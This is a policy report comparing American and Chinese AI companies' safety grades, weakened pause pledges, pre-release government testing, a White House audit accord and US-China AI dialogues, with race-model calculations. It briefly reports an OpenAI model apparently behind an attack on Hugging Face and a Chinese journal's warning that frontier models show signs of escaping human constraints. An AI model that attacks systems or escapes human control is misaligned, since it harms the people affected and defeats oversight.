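Seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The table compares the companies' overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 4.3, with those from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The last three columns give summer grades for three of the areas.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
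|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| Z.ai (China) | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| DeepSeek (China) | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F | F |

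In the summer edition, the five American companies averaged 1.78 and the three Chinese companies averaged 0.74 (calculated here). In the winter edition, the averages were 1.87 and 1.04. The panel and some indicators changed between editions, so small differences mean little.

All three Chinese companies failed risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities and testing by outsiders before release. No American company failed it. If grades were unrelated to nationality, the three Chinese companies would take the bottom three of the eight places by chance only once in 56 times. On current harms, which includes safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking and incident handling, Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI. The national averages in that area were close, at 1.48 and 1.37 if an F counts as 0.

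These grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis studied 857 models released by nine Chinese companies since 2021. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine models had results by launch. The companies may have tested other models privately. The study covered only Chinese companies, so it can't show how much more often American ones publish.

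National goals explain little of the difference between individual companies. Anthropic and xAI work under the same government, but their safety scores are 2.01 apart, about twice the gap between the two national averages. Goals for AGI don't predict the scores either. Among the companies whose leaders talk about AGI, Anthropic came first, Alibaba scored almost the same as Z.ai, and DeepSeek scored well below both.

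A company's position in the race probably matters more. If its models are too weak to help anyone make a biological weapon, it has less reason to test for that danger. Mistral also trails the frontier, and it failed risk assessment as the Chinese companies did. But it also failed on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba got a C-. The Future of Life Institute thinks the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. This suggests that being behind explains much of the weak risk assessment, while Chinese rules explain some of the better record on current harms. However, Mistral is only one company, and it operates under European rules that the institute also considers strong.

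Z.ai's conduct fits this explanation. It held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks after finding how good the model was at hacking, although nothing suggests that its goals had changed. It has been slower to plan for more distant dangers. The full winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reports that Z.ai had said it was developing a plan for existential risk. By the summer, it still had no published safety framework, and it got an F for existential safety, as did every other company outside the top three.

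### Pledges that depend on rivals

The leading American companies do more visible safety work, but they have become less willing to hold back alone. The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approach certain danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the companies' voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

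In the same period, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But they would stop only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under identical terms that everyone could verify. They didn't define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

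Companies in a coordination game would behave this way, since each would hold back if its rivals did, but not alone. Companies that wanted to keep racing would too, because they could support a pause they never expected to happen. The weakened pledges are better evidence that competition reduces caution, since the companies gave up commitments they had made and drew criticism for it, though they may also have found the old thresholds impractical.

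### What the two governments require

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the American government's centre for AI standards test their new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers for 30 days of access before a release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that some operators of critical infrastructure would also get early access, and that earlier drafts had asked for 90 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico, which called the shorter period a victory for the AI industry.

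Ten days later, in a move much less friendly to industry, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 only days after its public release. OpenAI later faced similar restrictions on its Sol model. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models returned on July 1.

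A government that mainly wanted 80 percent of the world market would be reluctant to take one of its country's best products away from customers. The order to withdraw Fable 5 fits the frontier goal better. It kept a powerful model away from foreign rivals, and withdrawing a model from sale doesn't by itself stop a company from using it to build the next one. But officials may have acted mostly out of fear of cyberattacks, since Fable 5 was the successor to Mythos, which had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software.

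It is hard to judge how strict the government's reviews are. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, describes a voluntary framework for them that the administration agreed on with leading companies in August but did not publish. In a coalition letter in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the president to publish it. Reviews tied to a release date can also miss models that a company never intends to release, such as the OpenAI model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

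China's binding rules also apply mainly once the public can use a system. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers to assess the security of services that could influence public opinion and to file their algorithms with regulators. The measures exempt systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to the Chinese public. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) covers loss of control, but it is nonbinding guidance.

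A country that cared mostly about diffusion would probably write rules like China's 2023 measures, but Chinese leaders would probably have wanted these rules even if AGI had been their main goal. The measures came two years before the AI Plus targets, and they continue a long history of government control over online content.

Chinese officials began to pay more attention to the dangers of frontier AI in 2026, in large part because of American models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute explains in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Beijing at first suspected Mythos was hype, or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. It then began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, refuse to share them and leave Chinese networks exposed.

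In November, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet ifeng. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), published that month in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. China hasn't yet turned either the promise or the warning into binding rules for frontier developers. Both followed a sharp rise in what models could do, but no comparable change in China's stated goals preceded them.

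Lee also expects Beijing to speed up the use of AI agents while tightening the rules, because it sees agents as a chance to leap ahead. A government that wants AI used everywhere has more reason to prevent everyday harm, but it also loses more from rules that slow adoption. Models in which a diffusion goal only reduces frontier effort leave out this second effect.

### Why audits may not slow the race

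On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). Gan describes its four layers of controls and audits: each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards.

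The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, although it mentions that governments might later turn its steps into law. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but described it as only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

Gan's model suggests that the accord won't slow the race, because it doesn't change what a lab gains by hurrying. Audits affect neither the prize nor the number of rivals, so a racing lab still waits another month only if that reduces the danger by 8.3 percent. If audits lead every lab to do more safety research, less danger remains for an extra month to remove, so waiting becomes less attractive and the labs speed up.

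The next table shows how much of the benefit this cancels. The third column, calculated for this report from Gan's equations, gives the chance of catastrophe if labs increased their safety research without changing the share of computing power they use for capability research.

| Computing power for safety | Computing power for capability research in a race | Risk if that share stayed at 50% | Risk after labs speed up | Risk under a common rule on speed |
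|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 65% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 46% | 54% | 4% |

If a quarter of computing power goes to safety, the faster race cancels about a quarter of the improvement. The risk still falls by 21 percentage points, which would be well worth having. But the accord doesn't require any particular amount of safety research, so the companies could comply with much smaller increases.

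The model also doesn't measure how well the audits would work. If an auditor could stop a dangerous training run, the audit would in effect limit speed. Without penalties, a company could continue after a bad result. Audits could also tell rivals about unreleased systems sooner, which helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results.

The accord covers only American companies, but in Gan's model a contest among three such labs is enough to produce a dangerous race.

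### From Beijing to Shenzhen

CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* finds little sign of progress on AI when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. Trump mentioned working together on safety standards, but his trade representative said the two sides hadn't discussed controls on chip exports. China announced a dialogue on AI afterwards, while the United States at first issued no similar statement. CSIS thinks both governments want the best commercial models and fear the security threats those models could create, so it sees less difference between their goals than the hopeful view assumes.

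The two governments went further at the September meeting, setting up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a Super Intelligence Dialogue to discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. But it is unclear how serious an incident would have to be to warrant using the channel, or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that such talks must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* still considered the new working groups important because they could help stop disputes from escalating.

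In Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That agreement goes beyond the one Xi made with President Biden in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

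The competition continued around the time of the meeting. Three days before it, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes a warm meeting that left chip disputes unresolved. Trump also spoke against global rules for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

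*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) explains that rivals sometimes work together even on sensitive technology. They may do so because they face a risk neither can manage alone, or because they want to avoid an escalation neither intends. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. The United States lost little by sharing them, and an accidental war would have harmed both countries.

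Neither the incident channel nor the military agreement requires a country to develop AI more slowly or give up customers, so countries would have the same reasons to accept them whether their goals were identical or different. The summits therefore can't show whether different goals make cooperation easier. Joint work on verification would be more informative, because its main use is to check limits that do require sacrifices. Bucknall and colleagues consider it one of the most suitable areas for rivals to work on together.

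China's interest in diffusion doesn't seem to have reassured American politicians. In a report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese open-weight models with the Huawei and ZTE equipment that spread through American telephone networks because it was cheap and good enough. The committee describes open releases as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and recommends building an American alternative. Building one would increase competition for users, and the suspicion behind it could also increase enmity.

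### Countries that don't aim to be first

The European Union and Britain have little chance of building the strongest model first, but a disaster would harm them too. In the earlier model of shared hazard, two racers with only the prize to lose have a 37 percent chance of avoiding disaster. If both halved their speed, the chance would rise to 61 percent, and a country outside the race would benefit without giving anything up. Such a country should therefore want limits on the racers, which would achieve much more than slowing its own developers.

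European law already seems to influence the leading companies, which have to follow it if they want European customers, wherever they do their research. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the United States and the EU.

The EU has recently become less strict about everyday uses of AI. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment also banned one clearly harmful use, apps that make fake nude images of people. The delay fits the view that deployment rules, which could slow adoption, are a greater burden for a region focused on diffusion. It is hard to reconcile with the simple prediction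 that such a region will worry more about deployment.

The EU also wants independence. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reports plans for seven very large computing centres at a cost of about €30 billion. The EU's envoy for industrial AI wants Europe to have 15 percent of the world's computing capacity by 2030, according to EUbusiness's *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (2026). Europe could later use these centres for frontier research, as China could with its computing clusters.

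Britain's behaviour is closer to the prediction. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham has indicated these principles should come before a British AI law.

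A country with few frontier developers would be expected to put international limits first. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British law could affect one of the leading laboratories. The proposed compact shares a weakness with the White House accord, since neither limits speed.

### What so few cases can settle

Comparing the United States and China can't isolate the effect of goals, because the two countries also differ in capability, access to chips, regulation and how much their companies publish. Adding more companies doesn't solve this, since companies in the same country share most of these conditions. The table gives a judgment on each prediction.

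| Prediction | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Developers in a country that cares less about the frontier do more safety work there | Contradicted by what companies publish, but private testing is unknown |
| Those developers give relatively more attention to everyday harm | Supported, though regulation may be the reason |
| Competition makes companies less willing to hold back alone | Supported by the weakened pledges |
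| Countries outside the race seek limits on the racers | Supported by Britain, with mixed evidence from the EU |
| Audits without a limit on speed leave the pace unchanged | Too early to test, two months after the accord |
| The laggard's fear of losing limits the leader's caution | Not testable while the same country stays ahead |
| Different goals make costly agreements easier | Not testable until the countries attempt one |

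Researchers would learn more from changes within one country than from further comparisons between countries. If American leaders adopted a strategy of diffusion while American models stayed ahead, researchers could check whether companies restored their pledges to pause. If China gained enough chips to compete at the frontier, they could check whether its companies tested more because their models were stronger, or less because they had more to win. Other conditions would also change in both cases, so researchers would need dated records of testing and release decisions from before and after the change.
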